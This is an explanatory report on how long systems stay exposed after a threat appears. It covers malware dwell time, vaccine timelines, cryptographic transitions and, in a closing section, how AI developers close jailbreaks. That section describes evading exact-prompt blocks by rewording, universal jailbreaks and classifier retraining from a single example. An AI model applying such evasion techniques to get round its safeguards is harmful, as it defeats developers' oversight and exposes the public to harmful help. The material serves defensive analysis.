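Samples of AI-related malware from real attacks are hard to tell apart from experiments. Unit 42, the research group of Palo Alto Networks, found that many uploads came from researchers or from companies testing their own defences. However, there are some real cases, such as PROMPTFLUX and PROMPTSTEAL, two malware families that Kutscher says query a language model during an attack to avoid detection.

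### How long intruders go unnoticed

Once an attacker is inside a network, the most important delay is dwell time, the time before anyone notices the intrusion. Kutscher reports that the median dwell time in Mandiant's investigations rose from 11 days in 2024 to 14 days in 2025. The median was 122 days for both espionage cases and cases involving North Korean IT workers, who get jobs at foreign companies under false identities.

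Kutscher thinks the increase probably reflects attackers' growing skill at evading defences. A larger share of espionage cases could also explain it, even if no type of intrusion took longer to notice. A short dwell time isn't always a sign of good detection, since ransomware gangs reveal themselves when they demand payment. In a sign of progress, organisations found the first evidence of an attack themselves in 52% of cases, up from 43% in 2024.

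Even a delay of hours can be too long. When one criminal group broke into a network and passed its access to another, the median time before the handover fell from more than eight hours in 2022 to 22 seconds in 2025. The second group may therefore be inside before anyone reads the first malware alert.

Mandiant's figures cover only its own investigations. They leave out organisations that hired another firm, dealt with the attack themselves or couldn't afford an investigation, and including these could raise or lower the median. They also leave out intrusions that nobody has noticed yet, which makes the median too low.

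Investigators can't always tell when an intrusion began. Attackers using BRICKSTORM, a program that gives them hidden access to network equipment, have stayed for nearly 400 days, but many organisations delete their logs after 90. If someone notices such an intrusion on day 400, the surviving logs begin around day 310, so without other evidence investigators can establish only the minimum time the attackers were there. Many of the affected devices also can't run ordinary security software, so antivirus studies leave them out.

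Most studies of detection delay also leave out malware that antivirus engines have not yet detected. *CHASE* (2026) mentions a malicious package in PyPI, the main public collection of Python code, that stole passwords and keys for Amazon's cloud service. It had been available since March 2021 and had 37,100 downloads when someone discovered it in November 2024. A study of known malware in early 2024 would have missed it, although it had been spreading for almost three years.

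## Vaccines: from identified pathogen to protected population

Developers usually test a vaccine for years because most of the people who receive it are healthy and a dose can't be taken back. By contrast, an antivirus firm can release a detection rule within hours and withdraw it the next day if it causes trouble. Published figures for the whole vaccine delay range from 6.4 weeks to several decades, and much of that range depends on when the count starts.

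### Ten years or eight months

The table gives four starting points for the COVID-19 vaccine from BioNTech and Pfizer, which the European Union authorised on 21 December 2020.

| Start | Date | Time to authorisation |
|---|---|---|
| Key patents filed | About 2010 | 10.0 years |
| Virus isolated | 7 January 2020 | 349 days |
| Genetic sequence shared | 12 January 2020 | 344 days |
| First trial in people | 23 April 2020 | 242 days |

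The 10.0-year figure comes from *Premarket Development Times for Innovative Vaccines* (2022), which counts commercial development from the filing of the patents that the manufacturer cited for its product. Those patents cover the technology, since the virus had not been discovered in 2010. The trial and authorisation dates come from *Factors associated with acceleration of clinical development for infectious diseases*, and the dates for the virus come from *How manufacturing won or lost the COVID-19 vaccine race*.

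For a new virus that an existing type of vaccine can probably handle, the delay is best estimated by counting from when the virus was identified, which gives about 11 months here. Ten years is a better estimate if the type of vaccine has yet to be invented.

Even the date of the threat can be hard to determine. *COVID-19 vaccines*, a review of how quickly vaccines reached their first trials, counts about nine years from a Zika outbreak in Micronesia to the first Zika vaccine trial in August 2016. That trial came three years after a larger epidemic in French Polynesia and six months after the World Health Organization (WHO) declared an emergency. The review gives 52 years from a major dengue outbreak to a trial, but it also mentions that Albert Sabin tested a dengue vaccine during the Second World War.

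### How many candidates get a licence

Counting from phase 2 gives shorter times because it leaves out the first safety trials and everything before them. MacPherson, Hutchinson and colleagues (2020) counted this way in *Probability of Success and Timelines for the Development of Vaccines*, which covers 23 emerging or re-emerging viral diseases. They grouped 606 trials, launched between January 2005 and March 2020, into 220 development paths, each covering one candidate vaccine for one disease. They checked which candidates the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had licensed.

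Of the 76 candidates that got beyond phase 1, seven received a licence within ten years of starting phase 2, and two more received one later. After adjusting for candidates followed for less than ten years, the estimated chance of a licence within ten years was 10.0% (95% confidence interval 2.6% to 16.9%).

| Vaccine | Years from phase 2 to US licence |
|---|---|
| Four vaccines against H1N1 swine flu | 0.1 to 0.2 |
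| H5N1 bird flu (Sanofi) | 1.8 |
| Ebola (Ervebo) | 5.0 |
| H5N1 bird flu (ID Biomedical) | 5.8 |
| Dengue (Dengvaxia) | 12.7 |
| H5N1 bird flu (Audenz) | 13.9 |

The nine vaccines took an average of 4.4 years, ranging from 6.4 weeks to 13.9 years. The median is 1.8 years, and without the four swine flu vaccines the average would be 7.8 years. Manufacturers adapted those four from the seasonal flu vaccine they already made every year. Only Ervebo and the second bird flu vaccine took close to 4.4 years, so the average is a poor forecast for any particular disease.

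Without influenza, the chance of a licence within ten years falls to 3.2%, based on a single success, Ervebo. Loss of demand after outbreaks ended does not explain most of the failures. When MacPherson and colleagues excluded 20 candidates whose trials stopped as an outbreak died down, the chance rose only to 13.5% overall and to 5.0% without influenza.

The study counts only US approvals, so it records vaccines against enterovirus 71 as unsuccessful, although China had licensed two. People can also benefit from a vaccine long before it is licensed. Contacts of Ebola patients in Guinea received Ervebo in a trial in 2015, but it did not get its US licence until December 2019.

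Pronker, Weenen and colleagues (2013), in *Risk in Vaccine Research and Development Quantified*, measured from an earlier stage, preclinical work in the laboratory and in animals. They examined 605 vaccine candidates that companies were developing between 1998 and 2009, and estimated that development takes 10.71 years and that a candidate has a 6% chance of reaching the market.

| Phase | Average duration in years |
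|---|---|
| Preclinical | 1.50 |
| Phase 1 | 2.48 |
| Phase 2 | 2.86 |
| Phase 3 | 2.64 |
| Regulator's review | 1.24 |

The total is a sum of averages for different sets of vaccines, and it assumes that the phases never overlap. Pronker and colleagues left discontinued projects out of the durations, so 10.71 years is roughly how long a project takes if it succeeds, and the estimated chance of success is 6%. They think the true duration is longer, because some early research happens before a project appears in any database. They also left out vaccines that were already on the market when they collected the data, which may make that 6% too low.

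Other estimates of success are several times higher. *Estimating Probabilities of Success of Vaccine and Other Anti-Infective Therapeutic Development Programs* gives 39.6% for company-sponsored vaccine programmes, counted from the start of clinical trials. *From Bench to the Clinic* cites a similar analysis that found 33.4%. These estimates cover infectious diseases in general, including many for which a good vaccine already exists and a company only has to make another. The successes in the 39.6% estimate are also concentrated, since 15 of its 27 disease categories had no approved vaccine. For a new disease, the earlier, lower estimates are a better starting point.

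### COVID-19, step by step

| Date | Step |
|---|---|
| 11 or 12 January 2020 (accounts differ) | Chinese authorities share the genetic sequence of the virus |
| 13 January | Moderna and the US National Institutes of Health settle the design of Moderna's vaccine |
| 16 March | First volunteer receives Moderna's vaccine |
| 23 April | First trials of the BioNTech/Pfizer and Oxford/AstraZeneca vaccines begin |
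| 2 December | The UK authorises the BioNTech/Pfizer vaccine |
| 21 December | The EU authorises it |
| 6 January 2021 | The EU authorises Moderna's vaccine |
| 29 January | The EU authorises the Oxford/AstraZeneca vaccine |

Moderna took 63 days to go from the finished design to the first injection, according to *The immunology of SARS-CoV-2 infections and vaccines*, and another 296 days to get EU authorisation. By Pronker's averages, the preclinical phase would have taken a year and a half, and the trials and review more than nine years. About 85% of the time saved therefore came after the first injection. The comparison is rough, but it suggests that the vaccine's speed owed much to the trials and review as well as to its famously quick design. Moderna started trials 38 days before BioNTech and Pfizer but got its EU authorisation 16 days after them.

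Developers saved much of the time by running steps in parallel that they normally run in sequence. According to *Coronavirus vaccine development*, many combined phase 1 with phase 2, or phase 2 with phase 3, and several candidates entered human trials before the results of animal tests were available. *From COVID-19 research to vaccine application* reports that the US company Inovio continued its animal studies during its phase 1 trial, which began in April 2020. Despite this early start, Inovio's vaccine never reached the market.

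Manufacturers also built production lines before anyone knew whether the vaccines worked. This is called manufacturing at risk, because the money is lost if the trial fails. Doses are then ready on the day of authorisation, though the trials take just as long. Governments paid for much of this early production. The US programme, Operation Warp Speed, aimed for 300 million doses by January 2021.

Other steps were quick because researchers had done the work years before the genetic sequence of the COVID-19 virus was published. Research on the related coronaviruses that cause SARS and MERS had shown that vaccines should target the spike protein on the virus's surface. The Oxford team had already worked on a MERS vaccine using the same carrier, a harmless modified virus.

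A phase 3 trial can't finish until enough volunteers have caught the disease. Suppose 10,000 people take part, half of them vaccinated, and 1% of the unvaccinated half fall ill each month. After one month, there will be about 50 cases among the unvaccinated, and only 10 among the vaccinated would be convincing evidence of protection. If the disease were a tenth as common, the same evidence would take ten months to collect. COVID-19 was spreading fast in 2020, which shortened the trials.

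### HIV and the vaccines that are not on the list

Researchers identified HIV, the virus that causes AIDS, in 1983. Forty-three years later, despite many attempts, there is no licensed vaccine. HIV accounted for 60 of the 220 development paths that MacPherson and colleagues found, more than any other disease, but only one HIV vaccine regimen had reached phase 3 since 2005. In Pronker and colleagues' data, the phases up to and including phase 3 add up to 17 years for HIV, and no candidate went on to regulatory review.

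Most people recover from COVID-19, so researchers can study successful immune responses to it. They have few such examples for HIV, which mutates quickly, persists inside immune cells and is almost never cleared. Pronker and colleagues found more generally that vaccines against acute infections took less time to develop and succeeded more often than those against chronic ones.

HIV also shows that an average success rate can mislead when applied to a single disease. MacPherson and colleagues put a candidate's chance of being licensed within 12 years of starting phase 1 at 7.1%. If each of the 60 HIV candidates had that chance independently of the others, the probability of at least one succeeding would have been about 99%. None did, so their failures are evidently not independent. When the obstacle lies in the virus, it stops every candidate, so having many of them is much less reassuring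 than it seems.

Development times for licensed vaccines understate how long a vaccine can take, because they leave out diseases that still have none. *From Bench to the Clinic* gives typical examples of four years for mumps, 15 for rotavirus and 28 for varicella (chickenpox). HIV is not on such a list because it still has no licensed vaccine after at least 43 years. If it were added to these three, one disease in four would take longer than 28 years, and might never have a vaccine.

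Truncation can produce a false trend for vaccines too. *How manufacturing won or lost the COVID-19 vaccine race* includes a chart on which the time from identifying a microbe to vaccinating 40% of people gets steadily shorter. Such a chart can include only microbes for which vaccination has already reached 40%, so one identified in 1900 can appear with a delay of 80 years, but one identified in 2007 can appear only if the delay was less than 20. The chart is therefore weak evidence that vaccine development has become faster, although the times for COVID-19 suggest that it has.

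### From authorisation to coverage

By the end of 2020, at least ten COVID-19 vaccines had some form of authorisation, but hardly anyone had been able to get one. Each leading manufacturer was working towards a capacity of about a billion doses a year. At two doses per person, vaccinating 40% of the world's population takes more than six billion doses, which is about a year's full output from six such companies.

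The allocation of doses then determined who waited longest. At the end of 2021, a year after the first authorisations, roughly 58% of the world's people had received at least one dose, but fewer than one in ten people in low-income countries had. Two years later, the share in low-income countries was still about a third. The 11 months from sequence to authorisation are therefore a poor measure of how long people in those countries were exposed, since most remained unvaccinated through the worst of the pandemic.

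Stockpiles can shorten this part of the delay, but only when a vaccine already exists. Gavi's *How a new global mpox vaccine stockpile could help the world respond* (2026) describes one that opened in September 2026. Gavi is an international alliance that buys vaccines for poorer countries. Mpox, a disease related to smallpox, was by then a long-running emergency that had affected 20 African countries in 2025. The stockpile should help with the next mpox outbreak.

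Some people decline an available vaccine, and the speed of its development can be one reason. *Premarket Development Times for Innovative Vaccines* was prompted by surveys in which people gave the rapid arrival of COVID-19 vaccines as a reason to hesitate. Its figure of 10.0 years for premarket development is partly a response to that concern. Faster development may therefore reduce coverage somewhat, though nobody seems to have measured by how much.

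A licensed vaccine may also give only partial protection. Dengvaxia is about 61% effective where dengue is common, and it can make the disease worse in some people. In such cases, the share of people vaccinated overstates the share protected.

### The 100 Days Mission

After COVID-19, governments and health organisations set a goal of having safe and effective tests, treatments and vaccines within 100 days of recognising a pandemic threat. The International Pandemic Preparedness Secretariat, which tracks progress towards this 100 Days Mission, judged in its *100 Days Mission Implementation Report* of January 2026 that the target was "not yet achievable in many areas". Funding for research on countermeasures had fallen again in the 2024 financial year. In 2025 the United States closed Project NextGen, which developed new vaccines and treatments, and a network of centres for antiviral drugs.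 Several European governments also cut their own budgets that year.

On 15 May 2026 the Democratic Republic of the Congo declared an outbreak of Ebola caused by the Bundibugyo virus, for which no vaccine existed. Scientists had known of the virus since 2007, according to Gavi's *Can two new vaccines help turn the tide against Bundibugyo Ebola?* (2026), but it was rare and they had concentrated on the more common Zaire virus, which the vaccine Ervebo protects against.

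| Date in 2026 | Step | Days since first report to WHO |
|---|---|---|
| 5 May | WHO receives the first report of cases | 0 |
| 17 May | WHO declares an international emergency, which starts the 100-day clock | 12 |
| 24 July | First volunteer receives Oxford's Bundibugyo vaccine | 80 |
| 4 August | First volunteers receive Moderna's | 91 |
| 25 August | Day 100 | 112 |
| October | An efficacy trial begins, with Ervebo | About 150 to 180 |
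| 30 November | Oxford's vaccine joins the efficacy trial | 209 |

The dates of the first injections come from IPPS's *Ebola (Bundibugyo) Day 75* (2026) and *100 Days Mission clock · Bundibugyo ebolavirus* (2026). The date of the first report follows from Lurie and Kelland's *100 days into the Bundibugyo emergency, unprecedented speed is still not enough* (2026), which places it 12 days before the emergency declaration.

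On Day 100, two vaccines were in phase 1 and none had begun an efficacy trial, so the effort missed its goal by a wide margin. The people in charge had expected this. In July, an expert at the Coalition for Epidemic Preparedness Innovations (CEPI), which funds much of this work, had said in CEPI's *Bundibugyo and the 100 Days Mission* (2026) that a vaccine within 100 days was unlikely.

The early steps were faster in 2026 than in the West African Ebola epidemic of 2014, when WHO took 138 days from the first report to declare an emergency. The first trial injection also took more than twice as long then as in 2026, even though work on a Zaire vaccine had already started. CEPI's *100 Days into the Bundibugyo response* (2026) credits existing vaccine technologies, laboratory networks and contracts for the speed. The Serum Institute of India, for example, produced enough of Oxford's vaccine for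 the first trials within 14 days of having the materials.

CEPI also reports that there was little animal data on any Bundibugyo vaccine and no quick way to measure immune responses. Cross-border agreements and transport delayed blood samples from survivors. Lurie and Kelland, who both work for CEPI, argue that the 100-day goal is within reach if governments pay for more preparation. CEPI was asking for US$128 million at the time, so it had a financial interest in making that argument. Its evidence supports the narrower claim that preparation speeds up the steps before the first injection. Oxford's vaccine took another 129 days to get from the first injection to the efficacy trial.

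Preparation had also helped with the later steps in Uganda. During an outbreak of the Sudan type of Ebola in 2022, WHO set up a system for getting candidate vaccines into a trial, but the outbreak ended before one could begin. When the virus came back, a trial started "with record speed", WHO's director-general said, according to MyJoyOnline. The vaccine was still unlicensed, but people at risk could get a dose through the trial.

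Ervebo was the closest thing to a ready-made vaccine for Bundibugyo. In May, WHO's advisers decided not to prioritise it, but they reversed that decision on 31 July after new data suggested it might offer some protection. In August, a group advising the Africa Centres for Disease Control and Prevention found no reliable evidence that it worked against Bundibugyo, but still recommended a trial and supervised use for frontline workers. An international group that manages the stockpile released 70,000 doses, 50,000 of them for health and other frontline workers. The two months between the WHO advisers' decisions were an avoidable delay if Ervebo works. If it doesn't, those workers will have received a vaccine that didn't protect them, and CEPI worries that its use could make people less willing to accept the new vaccines.

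Meanwhile, the country's confirmed cases rose to more than 7,200 by 13 September, according to CEPI's *New research set to strengthen epidemic intelligence and modelling* (2026). By 29 November there were 12,366, including 6,082 deaths, according to Xinhua's *First vaccine targeting Bundibugyo Ebola virus enters efficacy trial in DR Congo* (2026). More than 40% of the confirmed cases came in those last 11 weeks, when two candidate vaccines had already been given to volunteers.

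CEPI's *First vaccine designed for Bundibugyo ebolavirus begins efficacy testing in DRC* (2026) reports that the Serum Institute has made about 620,000 doses of Oxford's vaccine. That is about 50 for every confirmed case, so supply is not the obvious bottleneck this time. The trial uses ring vaccination, in which health workers vaccinate each patient's contacts instead of the whole population. If a vaccine works, a later campaign could do the same with relatively few doses. But it would need to find those contacts quickly, and Lurie and Kelland wrote in August that contact tracing and case reporting were far from good enough to support a rollout.

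### What AI has shortened so far

AI can predict the shape of a viral protein, suggest which part of it a vaccine should contain and pick out promising designs. IPPS writes that AI is cutting development times "from years to months", but its examples don't measure development time. VaxSeer, a system from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, chooses strains for flu vaccines, and its choices beat WHO's in nine of ten past seasons. Better strain choices could make a vaccine more effective, but they don't make it available any sooner. IPPS describes CEPI's AI platform, the Pandemic Preparedness Engine, mainly as a plan.

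Faster design would save little time when a vaccine's target is already known. Moderna designed its COVID-19 vaccine in 36 hours, according to CEPI, and EU authorisation came 361 days after China shared the virus's sequence, so an instant design would have saved less than 0.5% of that time. In the Bundibugyo response, designing Oxford's vaccine and making the first batch together took a few weeks out of 209 days. CEPI's account of what made the response fast does not mention AI.

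AI might save more time by reducing the number of failures. If each non-influenza candidate entering phase 2 has a 3.2% chance of being licensed, independently of the others, 22 candidates are needed for an even chance of at least one licence. Doubling each candidate's chance would reduce that to 11. But candidates for one disease tend to fail together, as they have for HIV, and a better design tool would help only if it overcame the shared obstacle. No vaccine study has yet shown such an improvement in success rates.

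Better designs would still have to go through trials. AI may help to plan a trial or find places where the disease is spreading, but it can't make volunteers be exposed to the virus sooner or show after a week that protection lasts a year. Factories, regulators and cold storage also limit how quickly people can be vaccinated.

AI is more promising for use between outbreaks, when researchers could use it to design vaccine candidates for many viruses, take the best through animal tests and phase 1 trials, and store some doses. For Bundibugyo, this could have saved the 80 days before the first injection and probably part of the 129 days after it. But it would cost money for every virus on the list, most of which will never cause a large outbreak, and a deliberately altered virus might not match any stored vaccine. Bundibugyo had caused two outbreaks before 2026, yet in 19 years nobody had taken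 a vaccine against it to a phase 1 trial.

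## Broken cryptography: how long a replacement takes

Cryptographers, unlike the vaccine makers who faced Bundibugyo Ebola, often have a replacement ready before anyone can break the old algorithm in practice, so most of the delay comes from switching to it. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which sets civilian cryptography standards, estimates that past transitions took 10 to 20 years (Pogorelec, 2026, *NIST starts the countdown to retire quantum-vulnerable encryption*).

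### Why switching takes longer than patching

A company can patch its own server without waiting for its customers, but an encrypted connection can use a new algorithm only when both ends support it. If 90% of browsers and 60% of websites support the new algorithm, and visitors with newer browsers don't favour particular sites, only 54% of connections can use it (0.9 × 0.6). A browser or website that drops the old algorithm can no longer connect to those that support nothing newer, so most keep both for years.

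Software libraries, security chips, certificates and network protocols must also support the new algorithm, and organisations often have to wait for their suppliers. Small devices designed for short signatures may not have room for longer ones. A signature takes up 384 bytes with RSA-3072 and 2,420 bytes with ML-DSA-44, one of RSA's replacements, according to slides by Regenscheid (2026) of NIST.

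The end of the exposure window depends on what the algorithm is for. A digital signature proves who wrote a message or a program, and a forged one works only on a recipient who still accepts the old algorithm. Key establishment is the step in which two computers agree on a secret key. Replacing a broken key-establishment algorithm does not protect messages that an eavesdropper has already recorded.

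The mathematician Michele Mosca expressed this problem as an inequality. Some data will be exposed if

x + y > z

where x is the number of years the data must stay secret, y is the number of years until the switch is complete, and z is the number of years until an attack becomes practical. Suppose a hospital must keep its records secret for 10 years, will take 5 years to switch, and faces a practical attack in 12. Everything it sends in the last three years before the switch will become readable too early, even though it finishes seven years before the attack exists.

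### MD5 and SHA-1

A hash function turns a file of any length into a short fingerprint, and a digital signature usually covers the fingerprint rather than the file. If an attacker can make a harmless file and a harmful file with the same fingerprint, called a collision, a signature on the harmless file is also valid for the harmful one. MD5 (1992) and SHA-1 (1995) were the most common hash functions for years.

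| Step | MD5 | Years since first weakness | SHA-1 | Years since first weakness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First serious published weakness | May 1996 | 0 | February 2005 | 0 |
| First full collision | August 2004 | 8.3 | February 2017 | 12.0 |
| Practical forgery shown | December 2008 | 12.7 | January 2020 | 14.9 |
| First known malicious use | February 2010 | 13.8 | None known | – |
| Official withdrawal for signatures | March 2011 | 14.8 | End of 2013 | **8.9** |
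| Removal from a major browser | October 2012 (Firefox) | **16.4** | January 2017 (Chrome) | **11.9** |

In 1996 Hans Dobbertin found a weakness in the core of MD5 and advised people to move to other functions. Xiaoyun Wang and her colleagues produced full collisions in 2004. In December 2008 a team led by Alexander Sotirov and Marc Stevens used about 200 PlayStation 3 consoles to forge the credentials of a certificate authority, a company that vouches for the identity of websites. The forgery would have let them impersonate any secure website, even one that had stopped using MD5, because browsers still accepted MD5 signatures. Website owners could not prevent this, so MD5's removal from browsers is the best end date for coverage.

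The authority whose MD5 signatures the team had exploited stopped using them within hours. But a Microsoft licensing service still issued certificates signed with MD5, and the makers of Flame, an espionage program discovered in 2012, used one to forge a certificate that disguised their malware as a Windows update. The forged certificate dates from February 2010, 14 months after the public demonstration. SHA-1 had been available as a replacement since 1995 and the stronger SHA-2 family since 2002.

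Wang, Yin and Yu announced in 2005 that they could find a SHA-1 collision with about 2,000 times less work than its designers intended, though this was still more than any computer of the time could do. In 2006, NIST told federal agencies to move to SHA-2, and it later banned SHA-1 for new signatures after 2013. Chrome dropped SHA-1 29 days before researchers at Google and the Dutch institute CWI published the first collision. Leurent and Peyrin carried out the more dangerous attack, in which a forger chooses how each file begins, in about two months on 900 rented graphics processors.

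Both replacements took more than a decade. Browsers kept accepting MD5 signatures for 3.8 years after the practical forgery, but Chrome stopped accepting SHA-1 signatures about three years before the practical forgery against SHA-1. Browser makers had that time because the attack on SHA-1 started slowly, and their experience with MD5 probably led them to use it. A forecast for another algorithm therefore needs separate estimates of how fast the attack will improve and how fast users will switch.

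Browsers are also an easy case, since a few companies control and automatically update them. In July 2024, almost 20 years after the first MD5 collisions, researchers showed how to exploit MD5 in RADIUS, a protocol that many company networks use to check logins. NIST plans to end its approval of SHA-1 for all remaining uses only at the end of 2030.

### The move to post-quantum algorithms

RSA and elliptic-curve cryptography protect most key establishment and signatures on the internet. In 1994 Peter Shor proved that a large enough quantum computer could break both. Nobody has built one yet, but NIST began looking for post-quantum algorithms, which are replacements that such a computer could not break.

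| Date | Step | Years since NIST's call |
|---|---|---|
| December 2016 | NIST asks for candidate algorithms | 0 |
| April 2018 | First conference on the candidates | 1.3 |
| August 2024 | NIST publishes three standards | **7.6** |
| 31 December 2030 | US deadline for key establishment in the most important federal systems | 14.0 |
| 31 December 2031 | US deadline for signatures in the same systems | 15.0 |
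| End of 2035 | Target for the whole federal migration | **19.0** |

Researchers spent much of the time before 2024 trying to break the candidates, and NIST's *Workshops and Timeline* (2017) lists five conferences up to April 2024. In 2022 one researcher broke a version of Rainbow, a finalist, in a weekend on a laptop, and two others broke SIKE, a later candidate, in about an hour on a single processor core. If NIST had chosen quickly, it might have picked one of these schemes, and users would have had to switch twice.

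An executive order of June 2026 set the 2030 and 2031 deadlines, according to Digital Watch's *US sets post-quantum cryptography deadlines for federal systems*. The White House's *Securing the Nation Against Advanced Cryptographic Attacks* (2026) gives one reason for the order as the risk that adversaries are recording data to decrypt later. That risk explains why the deadline for key establishment is a year before the one for signatures. GSMA's *Post Quantum Government Initiatives by Country and Region* lists similar dates for other governments, with Australia aiming to finish by 2030 and Canada by 2031 or 2035.

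In October 2026 NIST published its final transition plan, *Transition to Post-Quantum Cryptography Standards* (Moody, Perlner and colleagues, 2026). *NIST IR 8547 Final* (Ivezic, 2026) reports that the plan deprecates RSA and elliptic-curve algorithms at every approved key size after 2030. Deprecated algorithms remain permitted, but their users accept a known risk. The Regenscheid slides, which describe the 2024 draft, also give 2035 as the date after which these algorithms would be banned.

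Adoption so far has been fast where few companies had to act. Cloudflare, which delivers traffic for a large share of websites, reported in October 2025 that more than half of the human web traffic reaching it used post-quantum key establishment. Browser makers and Cloudflare had added the new algorithm, and users didn't have to do anything. The share has probably risen since, but it overstates protection because it doesn't cover the connection from Cloudflare to a website's own server, and because public websites were still proving their identity with the older signatures.

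### The warnings of December 2026

Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (July 2026) reports that its models found attacks on HAWK, a proposed post-quantum signature scheme, and on a shortened version of AES, the most widely used cipher for bulk data. Neither attack affected a system in use. The cryptographer Matthew Green, quoted in Willison (2026), thought there could not be a better time for AI to become good at breaking cryptography, since the world was already choosing new algorithms.

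On 2 December the National Security Agency (NSA) announced that AI companies had disclosed discoveries that affect "some cryptographic systems currently in use" (NSA, 2026). It urged the owners of the US government's classified systems to "immediately accelerate" their move to post-quantum algorithms. In a joint statement the same day, the NSA, CISA and the White House cyber office said there was no "immediate and widespread threat" (Matishak and Martin, 2026, *Feds*). Eight large technology companies backed the call to switch.

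NIST (2026) told organisations the next day to speed up their transition, starting with high-risk and critical systems. *Silence at NIST, Panic on X* (Soghoian, 2026) reports that NIST also plans to issue an earlier timetable for retiring the old algorithms, so some of the dates above may soon be outdated.

On 5 December, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI confirmed in a joint statement that their researchers had separately found weaknesses while testing unreleased models. The weaknesses lie in the underlying mathematics and do not affect NIST's post-quantum standards. The companies are withholding the methods and the exact dates of discovery. They now plan to finish their own switch in the first half of 2027 instead of several years from now, with critical systems done earlier. If they meet that deadline, the switch will have taken at most 207 days from the statement, compared with NIST's figure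 of 10 to 20 years for whole transitions. However, each company has to change only its own systems and can spend far more on the work than a hospital or a small business.

Nobody outside the briefed group knows which algorithms are affected, how much easier an attack has become, or whether anyone else has found the same weaknesses. Soghoian also asks whether the NSA already knew about them.

Filippo Valsorda, who maintains the Go programming language's cryptography library, thinks that 256-bit elliptic curves are probably broken or much weaker than people believed. Tsai (2026), in *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory*, quotes him reasoning that the attack must work on ordinary computers, because a quantum method would not be urgent without a machine to run it. His inference that the attack affects these curves is less certain. He based it on the algorithms that the NSA's guidance tells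 operators to remove, but Matishak and Martin note that none of these were approved for national security systems anyway, so the NSA could have published the same list without any new discovery. The security writer Bruce Schneier has since heard from a source he considers reliable that one such curve, P-256, was broken.

Even if that is right, a "broken" curve could take anywhere from minutes to millennia to attack. Breaking a 256-bit curve should take about 2¹²⁸ operations. An attack needing 2¹⁰⁰ would count as a serious break, yet a computer doing a billion billion operations a second would need 40,000 years to run it. The same computer would finish an attack needing 2⁷⁰ operations in 20 minutes. The official assurance of no immediate threat fits the 2¹⁰⁰ attack much better than the 2⁷⁰ one, but it doesn't show how quickly others could improve the attack.

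### What withholding the details does to the delay

Withholding the details of an attack on the old algorithms does not delay their replacement, because the post-quantum standards have been public since 2024. Adopting the new algorithms also reveals nothing about how to break the old ones, whereas attackers can use a software patch to find the flaw it fixes. The usual argument for publishing a flaw, that users need the details to protect themselves, is therefore weaker here than for most software.

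Secrecy shortens the exposure window only if people switch before an attacker makes the same discovery. Suppose an attacker would need two years to find the weakness independently. A company that switches in seven months is never exposed to forged signatures, while one that takes six years is exposed for four, even if the laboratories keep their results secret. The attacker could still decrypt any recorded messages that the first company sent before switching.

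The main uncertainty is how long that head start will last, and the evidence suggests it may be short. Two companies separately found weaknesses within months, although they haven't disclosed whether they found the same ones. The makers of Flame also developed a variant of the MD5 attack that academic researchers had never published, so a well-funded attacker doesn't have to wait for a paper. And once a public warning reveals that AI models have succeeded, other laboratories know that the search is worth making.

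Anthropic and OpenAI argue for careful disclosure, with restricted access to the findings and new safeguards to stop their models helping with attacks, rather than a halt to the research. They cite Turing Award winner Shafi Goldwasser, who wrote that slowing legitimate work won't prevent adversaries from making similar discoveries. Soghoian summarises a Reuters report of 6 December that the NSA had already shut down the laboratories' AI research on cryptography, and had proposed security clearances and a "first look" at findings for any work that continues.

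Keeping an attack secret temporarily gives defenders time to respond. But stopping the search for attacks would leave them unaware of weaknesses that someone abroad may be about to find, unless other countries' laboratories stopped too.

Secrecy also hinders defenders. An administrator who doesn't know which algorithm is weak can't decide which systems to replace first, and Soghoian fears that organisations will rush the change and cause outages. Independent experts can't check the discovery either. *Some notes about Anthropic's new results* (2026) points out that anyone can run the code to verify an attack that recovers keys in a few hours, while a subtle speed-up may need expert scrutiny even with a computer-checked proof. British officials have confirmed that an undisclosed discovery exists, which makes a false alarm unlikely but doesn't help anyone set priorities.

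The NSA warns that the algorithms a device uses to check its firmware (its built-in software) may be difficult or impossible to update after purchase. If they can't be updated, the delay lasts until the owner replaces the hardware, so buying a device without post-quantum signatures now can lengthen the exposure window by the device's whole working life.

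## AI safeguards: how long a jailbreak stays open

A developer that runs an AI model on its own servers can change the model's safeguards for every customer at once, which it couldn't do with fixed firmware. Most of the delay in closing a jailbreak therefore comes from noticing it, building something that blocks it, and checking that the block doesn't also stop ordinary users.

### The repair cycle

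A typical repair has six steps:

1. Somebody finds a jailbreak.
2. The developer learns of it, from a report or from its own monitoring.
3. Staff reproduce it to confirm that it works and to see what it unlocks.
4. They retrain a safeguard classifier, or the model itself, on examples of it.
5. They test the new version against the jailbreak and on harmless requests.
6. They deploy it.

The harmless requests in step 5 matter because nearly all traffic is harmless. If a service receives 10 million harmless requests a day, a classifier that wrongly blocks an extra 0.1% of them turns away 10,000 more each day.

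Repairs also differ in how much they block. A developer can block one exact prompt, but an attacker gets around that by changing a few words, much as malware authors get around a signature by changing a few bytes. Blocking a technique means recognising it in any wording and for any harmful request. To block a whole class of techniques, the developer must also stop related ones, including some that nobody has tried yet. A repair time means little unless we know which of these the developer blocked.

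A universal jailbreak is a single method that unlocks harmful help on a wide range of requests. Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026), in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It*, cite research by one of them that combined simple, public techniques and found tens to hundreds of universal jailbreaks in two of four leading models. If a developer blocked these one at a time, the model would stay open until the last one stopped working.

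### Learning from one example

Peng, Michael and colleagues (2024), in *Rapid Response*, tested how well a developer could block a jailbreak strategy after seeing very few examples. They used six known strategies to get harmful answers from three language models, including OpenAI's GPT-4o. They then gave the defence one successful example of each strategy.

One example of a jailbreak is too little to train a classifier on, so another language model wrote imitations that asked for other kinds of harmful help, making 1,000 attempts per strategy. Peng and colleagues used the imitations and ordinary requests to retrain a classifier that checks each request before the main model sees it.

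The success rate of new attacks using the same six strategies fell by a factor of more than 240. For variants the defence had never seen, such as the same strategy with an added disguise, it fell by a factor of more than 15. Out of 1,000 attacks that would have succeeded before, about four would still succeed if they used the same strategies, or about 64 if they were unseen variants.

Much of this came from the imitations. Without them, the retrained classifier let through an average of 12% of attacks across both tests, compared with about 1.3% when it had the full set. Peng and colleagues also tried having a language model write text patterns, much like malware signatures, to filter out the attacks. The patterns worked well against the original strategies but noticeably worse against the variants.

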